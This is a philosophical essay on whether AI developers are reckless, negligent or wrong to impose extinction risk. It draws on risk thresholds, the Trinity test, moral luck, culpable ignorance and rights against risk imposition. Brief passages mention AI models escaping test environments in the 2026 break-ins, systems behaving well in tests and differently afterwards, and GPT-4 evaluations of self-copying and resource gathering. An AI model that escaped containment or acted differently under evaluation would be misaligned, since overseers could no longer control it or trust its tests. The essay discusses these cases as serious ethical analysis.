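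One objection is that some risks are too small to matter. Häggström points out that whenever he crosses a street, there is a minute chance that he will set off a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Nobody thinks he needs to justify crossing the street. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that he does have a justification, because wanting to cross is reason enough to take so small a risk. A minimum level of risk may still be useful to courts, because it stops prosecutors from charging people over tiny dangers merely because they dislike the motive. That is a reason to keep the word "substantial" in a statute, but it doesn't show that the size of a risk matters morally apart from the reasons for taking it.

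If Alexander and Ferzan are right, the first and third premises combine into the single premise that building advanced AI imposes a greater risk than the developer's reasons can justify. The size of the risk then doesn't determine by itself whether the developer is reckless, but it still matters a great deal, because a larger risk needs a better reason.

### Where a line might lie

Häggström begins with a taxi driver stuck at a bridge that has started to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save his passengers five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, because a 1% risk of death is far too high for a gain of five minutes. The potential benefits of advanced AI are much greater, but it is hard to decide how much more risk they could justify.

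Scott Aaronson's limit of 2% is the highest anyone has put their name to. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson defined this limit, which he called the "Faust parameter", more narrowly than people who quote it usually do. It is the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept "in order that we should all learn the answers" to humanity's greatest questions, such as the quantum theory of gravity and the nature of consciousness, so far as they have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Applied to eight billion people, that is 160 million expected deaths. Someone might risk his own life at those odds out of curiosity, as explorers have, but it is much harder to defend risking the lives of people who would rather live than learn the answers.

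Aaronson has also estimated a 2% chance that superintelligent AI will destroy all humans, which is easily confused with the 2% risk he would accept. He explains in *On being wrong about AI* that he half-jokingly took the geometric mean of 50%, which his most worried friends might consider sane, and 0.1%, which all his other friends might. (The square root of 0.5 × 0.001 is about 0.022.) He has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that governments need to be more cautious about AI and that he wished he had reached this view sooner.

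An expected-value calculation gives a much stricter answer, since even the one-in-a-million risk that Häggström considers means 8,000 expected deaths. He doubts such sums more when they include people not yet born. On the philosopher Nick Bostrom's largest estimates of how many people might one day live, even a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of extinction would mean the loss of trillions of expected lives, and anyone who took that seriously could never cross a street. So Häggström doesn't name his own limit. He says only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model.

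The strictest proposal comes from physics. In 1999 and 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists used the survival of the Moon and the rarity of certain stellar explosions to put an upper limit on the danger. One group's main result was that ten years of experiments had at most a one-in-50-million chance of destroying the planet, which its members called safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that this limit still allowed for 120 expected deaths. He concluded that, to be consistent with the standards governments already applied to radiation, the chance of a global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if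 nobody cared about future generations.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year, which is ten trillion times Kent's limit. An accelerationist could fairly object that the limit is too strict. The collider offered knowledge that few people would ever use, whereas advanced AI might save millions of lives, and Alexander and Ferzan hold that a better reason can justify a larger risk. It is also doubtful, as Kent himself suspected, that anyone could prove a new technology to be that safe. But the limit would have to be about ten trillion times higher to permit the risk Hubinger estimates, and a somewhat less strict standard would fall far short of that.

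### Risks that accumulate

The collider physicists also made a mistake that matters more for AI than for colliders. They said that their bound on the risk made it safe to run the experiments for 500 million years. But if the true risk were as high as their bound, each ten-year run would have a one-in-50-million chance of disaster, and the Earth would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all 50 million runs. Kent pointed out this error. He also criticised the reassurances of the other group, which had described bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving a "comfortable margin of error", and the group then withdrew them.

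The same arithmetic applies to AI, with much bigger numbers. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, humanity's chance of survival would drop below one half with the 35th release, and several companies release new models every few months. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk of each to about 1 in 1,700.

The 35-release figure assumes that each release carries an independent risk. If there is instead a 2% chance that the standard way of training AI is fatally flawed and a 98% chance that it is perfectly safe, the releases share a single risk, and the total risk from all 35 is still 2%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the risk may grow as models become more capable, so the 35-release figure is not a forecast. But a developer who would accept a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of advanced AI still has to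 spread that 2% over every model released on the way there, including its competitors' models.

### The Trinity test

People have knowingly considered a risk to everyone on Earth at least once before. In 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and causing more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago arm. Meanwhile Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely, as he recalled in a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Emil Konopinski and others then studied it more thoroughly and reached the same conclusion. Hours before the first bomb test,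 at the Trinity site in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

Compton's threshold became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about a conversation with him in *The American Weekly*. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton had decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was less than three in a million, and that the calculations had come out slightly below that. Compton told Buck that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. The number is uncertain, because Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

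Kent doubts that any calculation produced the figure of about three in a million. Konopinski's analysis contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe answered that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In 1991 Bethe had called the whole idea "absolute nonsense" and said that Compton had never seen the calculations. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. Kent infers that Compton did state the figure and did regard it as the highest risk he could accept, even in a war against Hitler.

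Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, thinks Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and made the worry sound sillier than it had been. In a comment that Horgan reproduces, Wellerstein says Konopinski and his co-authors found that the burning air would always lose more energy than it produced. But at the most dangerous temperature it lost only about 1.6 times as much, which was uncomfortably close given how uncertain the physics was. No bomb could come near that temperature. Still, their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström takes this as a sign that the people in charge went ahead without being sure, but the report is dated 1946, so it is weak evidence of what anyone thought before the test. Teller had the calculation redone in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, with the same result. In the 1970s scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory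 in California, showed that even igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 200 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as there is in the water.

The dispute makes Compton's figure worthless as an estimate of the danger. It is better evidence of what a responsible official thought he could admit to the public, and Kent notes that nobody seems to have objected at the time. Applied to today's population, it is far stricter than Aaronson's limit and far looser than Kent's:

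| Whose figure | Chance of catastrophe | Accepted for the sake of | Expected deaths among eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's limit | 2% | Answers to humanity's greatest questions | 160 million |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | An atomic bomb in wartime | 24,000 |
| Kent's limit | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year | A physics experiment | 0.000008 a year |
| Hubinger's estimate for AI | Above 10% within a decade | Not a limit | Above 800 million |

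All three limits in the table are below 10%, so a developer who shares Hubinger's estimate can't seriously say that the risk is insubstantial. Taking that risk could still be justifiable, because the limits come with different benefits, and a person who thought humanity would otherwise be doomed might accept a higher risk. A developer who thinks the risk is one in a million is in a stronger position, because reasonable people disagree about risks that small.

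The physicists of 1945 could also use equations to check whether nitrogen fusion would sustain itself, and they found that it wouldn't. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds the resemblance to Konopinski's report eerie. Even with good equations, experts can be badly wrong about a new technology. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that the chemist George Kistiakowsky stood in the open five miles from the Trinity bomb because he expected an explosion of about one kiloton, but the actual yield was 18.6 kilotons.

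### If the gamble turns out well

The first atomic test didn't ignite the atmosphere, and GPT-4 didn't take over the world. If superintelligence also turns out well, many people will feel that its builders did nothing wrong. Most of us believe that people deserve blame only for what they can control. But we also blame people much more when their carelessness kills someone, even if the victim was there only by chance. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck, after papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published in 1976.

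Peters's case shows how far the two ideas can diverge. He had been driving dangerously for almost an hour before he hit anyone, and had nearly sideswiped another car. If the road had been empty when he reached for his phone, he would have faced a charge of drunk driving and perhaps one of endangerment, a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania. Because the road wasn't empty, he was sentenced to nineteen and a half to thirty-nine years. His drunkenness, speed and heedlessness would have been the same either way. Pennsylvania's judges partly recognise this, since they describe aggravated assault as equivalent to a murder in which "for some reason, death fails to occur". As Dougherty explains, the two crimes require the same malice and differ only in their results.

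Alexander and Ferzan conclude that results should make no difference to how much blame a person deserves. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman puts this less drastically. He says an unlucky driver is to blame *for more things* than a lucky one, because he has deaths to answer for, but he isn't *more to blame*. This fits both the ordinary feeling that Peters should have to live with the two deaths for the rest of his life and the thought that a driver who did the same and got home safely has no right to feel superior. On this view, a developer who gambles recklessly with everyone's life and wins is as blameworthy as one who loses, although the winner is to blame for much less.

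A good outcome is poor evidence that the risk was lower than people feared. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a project carried a 10% risk and that it carried none. If everyone survives, her confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely either way. Even if the risk later proves to have been zero, as it did with the atmosphere, that doesn't change what the developer believed when deciding to go ahead. A man who fires what he thinks is a loaded gun at his neighbour shows the same disregard for her life even if the gun is empty.

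Williams was more sympathetic to the idea that success can justify a choice afterwards. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who deserts his family to paint in the South Seas without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought the painter may look back on his choice as justified if he becomes a great artist, but can't if he fails. Some AI developers may likewise believe that later generations will forgive them if the technology delivers what they hope. But Williams added that even a successful Gauguin might have no justification to offer the people he wronged. His wife and children could admire the paintings and still have a complaint. Similarly, people whom a developer exposed to a 10% chance of death could benefit from the cures AI brought them and still object to having been put at that risk.

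With extinction, people also couldn't wait for the result before deciding whom to blame. Survivors, a jury and an appeal court could look back on what Peters did. If a developer's gamble killed everyone, nobody would be left to review it, so people could only ever review gambles that didn't end in extinction. If they judged by results, they would acquit every developer they were able to judge, however large the risk had been.

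## How blame depends on what the builder believes

Nobody can consciously disregard a risk they don't believe in. Many accelerationists think AI is so unlikely to kill everyone that the danger isn't worth worrying about. If they are sincere, they aren't reckless, but they could still be negligent, depending on how good their reasons are and how they arrived at them.

### Reasons to think extinction unlikely

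In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code and doesn't want anything. But people who fear extinction are worried about systems that pursue a goal competently, whether or not they feel any desire for it, just as a chess program can beat a person without wanting anything in the human sense.

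The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a better argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which is that people will try an AI system on less important work before putting it in charge of anything important, and a system that carries out instructions in disastrous ways will fail at that stage. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to correct mistakes. The argument is weaker if a system can behave well during tests and differently afterwards, or if companies cut testing short to keep up with rivals. The break-ins of summer 2026 count against it to some extent, because the models escaped while still in test environments. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was the kind of early, non-fatal warning they would expect.

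Cal Newport, also a computer scientist, focuses on current AI agents, which are ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out. He doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because the abilities of language models are so uneven. He thinks the real danger comes from one narrow design, in which companies give agents hacking tools and few safety checks and leave them running unsupervised for days. He thinks companies could stop building those agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue.

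Other sceptics attack the estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Evan Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assume the people who make AI know best, when the industry has set the terms of the debate. Both complaints are fair, but a lack of data doesn't support a low figure any more than a high one. Someone who says that nobody can know the odds, as Guillaume Verdon does, can't also claim to know that they are negligible.

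A sceptic who wants to dismiss the danger altogether needs an estimate well below 0.01%, which is the upper bound that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists for Yann LeCun's estimate. A risk of exactly 0.01% would mean 800,000 expected deaths, and it would be about 33 times the limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb.

### What experts believe

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half of those who answered said 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it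 asked about extinction or a similar outcome in four different wordings, and that the median answer was about 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That answers the complaint about wording, but only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, and if sceptics like Dietterich were more likely to refuse, the result is too high.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. But someone may worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening, and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. The response rate, 7.6%, was also lower than AI Impacts', and the researchers answered in mid-2024, two years before the break-ins.

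Two newer studies covered disasters short of extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked a panel to consider one future where AI remains a capable assistant and another where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Kauk (2026) reports the spread of answers to AI Impacts' survey in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

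| Survey | When experts answered | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, with figures from Kauk | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Their greatest single worry | 3% named existential risk |
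| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | A catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | At least 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | A panel of AI experts | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Kauk also asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, and their median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but this adds little evidence because the models were trained on human writing, probably including the surveys themselves.

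None of these studies establishes how likely extinction is, but they show that many researchers agree with developers who put the risk near zero. They also make it hard for anyone in the industry to claim that only cranks take the danger seriously. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

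### When ignorance is an excuse

Suppose an executive at an AI company owns shares that will make him rich if the company's next model succeeds. He sincerely believes that extinction by AI is science fiction. Several colleagues have warned him that the risk is real, but he has never looked into their arguments.

W. K. Clifford described a similar man in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that she is old and has often needed repairs, and people have suggested that she may not be safe. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that she has survived many storms, puts his trust in Providence and stops suspecting her builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks, everyone aboard drowns, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the owner was guilty of those deaths because he had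 no right to that belief on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

If the executive became confident in the same way, by pushing doubts aside because acting on them would cost money, Clifford would blame him too. But people who reason like this seldom notice it. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and had them bargain over a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. Some students learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew beforehand, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of the others. Knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence, even though they earned a bonus for correctly guessing what the judge would award. An executive who took his shares before considering the danger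 is in the same position as the students who knew their side first.

Financial interest is a reason to recheck a belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. The same suspicion applies to safety researchers and people who write books about doom, because their careers depend on the danger being real.

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) places the fault before the harmful act. In one of her cases, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He didn't know the treatment was dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", because it left him in the dark when he later did the harm. If we blame him, we have to trace the blame back to that failure. Smith found it hard to say whether he is then to blame for the baby's injury or only for not reading the journal.

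The executive has also skipped his reading, and he may not be unusual. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This doesn't prove that reading would have changed their minds, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to study it. The doctor would have learned a definite fact from the journal, whereas the executive would have found experts disagreeing. But he would still have learned of a risk, because many well-informed people put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. A few hours' reading is not much to ask of someone whose work might endanger everyone, so on Smith's account he is at fault at least for not doing it.

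Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman are much more forgiving. Both accept that ignorance excuses unless the person is to blame for being ignorant, and they apply that rule again at each earlier step. The executive is to blame for building the model only if he is to blame for not knowing the danger, and he is to blame for that only if he is to blame for not reading about it. If he didn't realise that he ought to read about it, that excuses him too, unless he is to blame for not realising it. So he is to blame only if his ignorance traces back to something he did while knowing it was wrong, such as staying away from a safety briefing he knew he should attend because he might have to resign if he went. Rosen concluded in 2004 that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone deserves blame, because we so rarely know whether the person knowingly did wrong at some earlier point.

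Their view also excuses some people who accept the danger, because it treats ignorance of right and wrong as an excuse, as well as ignorance of facts. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and honestly believes it is right to continue would therefore have an excuse even if continuing is wrong.

Many philosophers think this excuses far too much. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from arrogance, laziness or a habit of dismissing others, even if they didn't notice the fault at the time, as long as we could reasonably have expected them to do better. This seems right about the executive, who had colleagues to warn him and every opportunity to listen. A junior engineer who heard from everyone she trusted that the worry was silly has a much better excuse. Even Rosen and Zimmerman excuse only the person, so others may still have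 good reason to stop the work.

### Acting when experts disagree

Now suppose the executive does the reading, considers the arguments carefully and still thinks extinction very unlikely. He is no longer culpably ignorant. But he now knows that capable people disagree with him, and he might be wrong.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 90% chance that her own group's figure is right and a 10% chance that the other group's is. She should then act on a risk of 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is almost 18 times her original figure. Some philosophers reply that a person who has assessed the arguments well needn't change her estimate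 merely because others disagree. Even so, she would have to be extremely sure of herself to stay near 0.12%, since giving the other group's figure just a 1% chance of being right would more than double her own.

The weight a warning deserves depends on how likely the speaker is to be right. A crank deserves almost none, so careful people can't be manipulated by just anyone who names a frightening number. When a doctor claimed in 1998 that a common childhood vaccine might cause autism, other doctors were right to keep vaccinating, and large studies soon showed that the claim was false. Researchers can't run a study like that on a superintelligence before someone builds one.

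A person may also be entitled to hold a belief but not to risk other people's lives on it. If one engineer tells a cinema owner that his roof is sound and another says it has a one in ten chance of falling that night, the owner may honestly find the first more convincing. He should still keep the cinema shut until someone has checked the roof. He would lose only an evening's takings, though, and a sceptic about AI risk may think that people would lose much more by delaying AI.

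### Blaming people who believe in the danger

The philosopher Émile Torres, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction and is more concerned about harms that AI companies have already caused, such as exploiting workers. But in Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres argues that the developers' own statements are enough to condemn them.

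Torres imagines a neighbour called Tom, an amateur chemist who experiments in his apartment. Tom says that his latest experiment might "have some part to play in curing cancer", but that by his own calculations there is a reasonable chance it will blow up the building. Although Tom may be lying or deluded, Torres calls the police, who confiscate his equipment. Torres argues that AI companies have said the same thing about the whole world and carried on working.

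The story supports two different conclusions. Torres has reason to call the police because Tom might be right, since a chemist's warning about his own flask is some evidence that it is dangerous. That is an argument for precaution, and it weakens if the listener has good grounds for thinking the speaker mistaken, as Newport believes he has about AI. The other conclusion is that Tom deserves blame even if the flask contains only water. Newport needs something like this when he condemns Anthropic's staff for building what they themselves believe could be a weapon of mass destruction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* puts the principle in its title. Spelled out, the argument for blame runs as follows:

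1. The developer believes that the work might kill everyone.
2. Someone who does what they believe might kill others, without what they could reasonably regard as a good enough reason, shows serious disregard for those people's lives.
3. The developer has no such reason.
4. Therefore the developer deserves blame, whether or not the danger is real.

Criminal law gives some support to the idea that blame can rest on a false belief. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a man admitted to customs officers that he believed he was carrying illegal drugs. The substance was harmless vegetable matter, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offence. Under the Model Penal Code, people are likewise guilty of an attempt if they would have committed the crime had the facts been as they believed. Zimmerman coined the word "accuse", the reverse of an excuse, for a fact that makes someone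 blameworthy even though their act was not wrong. A false belief that one is endangering others could be such a fact.

The comparison isn't exact, because Shivpuri meant to deal in drugs and no developer means to cause extinction. A closer case is a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger without knowing that the cartridge is a dud. He deserves blame, just like the man who fires an empty gun that he believes is loaded. So it seems right that a belief can be enough for blame.

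The third premise is much harder for Torres and Newport to establish. If developers are to blame because of what they believe, their other beliefs count too. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks says that developers continue partly because they think they are racing less responsible companies. A developer may believe that developing advanced AI could kill everyone, but that leaving it to others is more likely to. This developer is not like the man with the revolver, or like Tom, who could make the building safe by putting down his test tube. A critic who holds the developer to the first belief must also address the second, either by showing that it is false or by using Clifford's argument to say that the developer adopted it because it was convenient. Either way, the argument no longer rests only on what developers admit.

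Torres also compares developers to someone who says he has a gun and might shoot you. The comparison is misleading because the gunman is making a threat, while Hubinger was warning of something he hopes won't happen. The word "threatened" in Newport's title blurs the same difference.

### Candid developers and those who deny the risk

If believing in the danger makes a developer reckless, admitting the belief looks like a confession. Hubinger gave a figure and drew worldwide condemnation, while people at other companies who called the danger science fiction, or said nothing, drew much less. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years, unless regulation or a coordinated slowdown prevents it. If blame rose with the figure a person admitted to, Williams would be far guiltier than Hubinger,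 even though he was warning people what would happen if nobody acted.

Blaming people for what they admit would also encourage them to keep quiet. In a post that Zeteo reproduces, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers already word things carefully for the press while expressing fear in private. The public can't judge whether a risk is acceptable if the people who know the technology best are afraid to describe the risk.

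How much blame developers deserve for taking the risk depends on what they believe and do, not on what they say. An executive who privately shares Hubinger's estimate but publicly laughs at it takes the risk as knowingly as one who admits it, and also deceives people. He appears less guilty only because nobody can prove what he thinks. Someone who sincerely denies the danger may actually be less to blame, but Clifford and Smith would not excuse him if his confidence is careless or convenient.

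Candour also deserves some credit, because it lets other people protect themselves. But a warning doesn't make the dangerous act acceptable. A driver who tells his passengers that the brakes may fail has treated them better than one who hides it, but he still shouldn't drive them down a mountain.

Aviation has a way to encourage honesty without excusing the conduct reported. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a penalty for it. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or deliberate violations. Developers build their models deliberately, so a similar rule for AI could protect an employee who reports a danger without permitting the company to continue.

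Governments could also make a company's obligations depend on what it builds instead of what its staff admit to believing. Torres demands that AI companies either show that their systems are completely safe or stop. Nobody could meet that standard, but a more realistic one would apply equally to Hubinger's employer and a company run by sceptics, so neither would gain by denying the risk.

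## Whether exposing everyone to the risk without consent wrongs them

Even if a developer estimates the danger carefully, admits it openly and wishes everyone well, the people who might die could still complain that nobody asked them. By contrast, the taxi driver in Häggström's example, who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, asks his passengers first, and they can refuse.

Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for AI. A crash would kill four people, including the driver, while AI could kill eight billion, although its possible benefits are also far greater than five minutes. And Altman has asked almost none of them for permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. That seems right about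 permission but less obvious about the others, because the possible benefits are larger too, and the unknown odds could be lower than people fear.

The lack of consent matters only if people had a claim to be asked. People don't need their neighbours' consent to use a toaster, even though toasters occasionally burn houses down.

### Russian roulette on a sleeping person

The philosopher Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Smith thinks the man violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him, and the state could justifiably punish him. But the sleeper suffered no harm, so the right that was violated cannot be a right not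 to be harmed. The obvious suggestion is that people also have a right not to be put at risk of harm.

If exposing people to a risk without their consent wrongs them, they can complain about AI before any disaster happens. Many of them are like the sleeper, since they have never heard of the company that is risking their lives.

But almost everything we do puts someone else at risk. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it in later work. In Smith's version, a man's toaster has a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If every risk infringes a right and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may use a toaster, or drive a car, since road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

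Nicholas Decker's 2026 blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same point to defend building advanced AI. We may run somebody over when we drive to work, or give someone the flu when we talk to them. Critics who condemn developers merely for risking other people's lives would therefore have to condemn themselves. Decker adds that once critics argue about which numbers are acceptable, they have "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only outcomes matter, and must weigh AI's benefits like everybody else.

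Decker is right that risking lives cannot be wrong in every case. His further claim doesn't follow, because someone who believes in rights can still think the size of an intrusion matters. A stranger who camps in your garden for a month wrongs you more than one who steps on the grass, but that doesn't mean property rights are really sums of pleasure and pain. Critics still need to explain why it is wrong to expose others to the risk of Russian roulette but not to the risk of making toast.

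### What separates roulette from toast

On the simplest account, people have a right not to be exposed to risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000, but no right against smaller ones. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% is far above any threshold anyone would propose, so this account would be enough to condemn a developer who agrees with him.

The threshold works less well for smaller risks. Suppose the man mixes one revolver, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, into a pile of 100,000 that are otherwise empty. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the sleeper. The chance of a death is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, yet a bystander could still rightly stop him. Smith also discusses a man with toxic waste to dump. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, a million people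 downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. Under the threshold, only the neighbour has a complaint, although the river is much worse, with about a 63% chance that someone comes to harm. Nobody can spread extinction risk thinly over a population this way, because each person's risk is as large as the risk to everyone. But a company could still spread it over many releases.

David McCarthy gives up the threshold and accepts that every risk infringes a right, but he denies that this makes every risk wrong. For example, if you are dying and a stranger owns the drug you need, you may take it when there is no time to ask, even though you infringe the stranger's rights. On this view, developers infringe everyone's rights but may have a good enough reason to do so. Smith objects that people impose risks for reasons as trivial as wanting toast, and that a right is worth very little if such a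 reason can override it.

Intention does not separate the cases either. Thomson and McCarthy suggested that the man with the revolver means to impose a risk, whereas the man with the toaster only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour because someone has offered him a slice of toast. He wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than a man who plays because he enjoys the danger.

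Nozick had noted instead that driving and mining are useful and a normal part of life. Smith doubts that this matters, since making toast would not become a kind of assault if few people owned toasters. By the same reasoning, having more than a billion users does not give AI's makers permission to endanger them.

Smith himself suggests that we have a right against actions that could kill us without anything unusual happening. If the toaster kills the neighbour, the death needs an explanation, perhaps that the wiring was faulty and the owner had gone out. No such explanation is needed if the revolver kills the sleeper, because the bullet had to be somewhere, however many revolvers the man chose from.

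Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If a company built one anyway and it killed everyone, he would hardly need to ask how it could have happened. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask, because they expect an unreliable system to fail at less important work before anyone puts it in charge of something vital. On Smith's account, whether a risk violates our rights depends on whether the harm would need a special explanation, so they and Hubinger disagree about whether developers are violating anyone's rights, and learning the exact probability might not settle it. Smith offers only a tentative reason why we should have a right against harms that need no such explanation: faulty wiring shares the responsibility for a fire, while the man with the revolver has nothing else to blame.

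Two other philosophers' accounts fit driving better. Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. We each accept some danger from the other's driving, and in return we can both drive to work. This explains why drivers may endanger each other but drunk drivers may not, since drunk drivers impose more risk than they allow others to impose.

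Advanced AI does not look like such an exchange. A few companies impose the risk, and a farmer in Niger imposes no comparable risk on them. A defender could say that the arrangement still benefits the farmer overall because he will get better medicine and a richer country, but that depends on how large his gains are and whether they reach him. Compensation can also make a risky practice fairer, as when a careless driver's insurer pays the victim. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with routine activities of this kind and distinguishes them from one-off, large-scale risks. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

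John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people narrows their options, and so their control over their own lives, even if they never come to harm. If I hide traps along a path through the woods, you can no longer walk there safely, even if you happen to go another way. People can avoid most dangers, for example by moving away from a chemical plant or refusing to fly, but they can't move out of reach of a superintelligence. However, even a neighbour's toaster removes an option, because it could start a fire and you can no longer live free of that risk. Oberdiek therefore still needs a test for which risks people may impose on each other, and he looks for it in contractualism.

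### What developers could say to each person

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is right only if the agent could justify it to every person it affects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that such an act must follow from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, and that people may reject a principle only for personal reasons. They may not add up many people's small complaints to outweigh one person's large one. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we have to save Ann.

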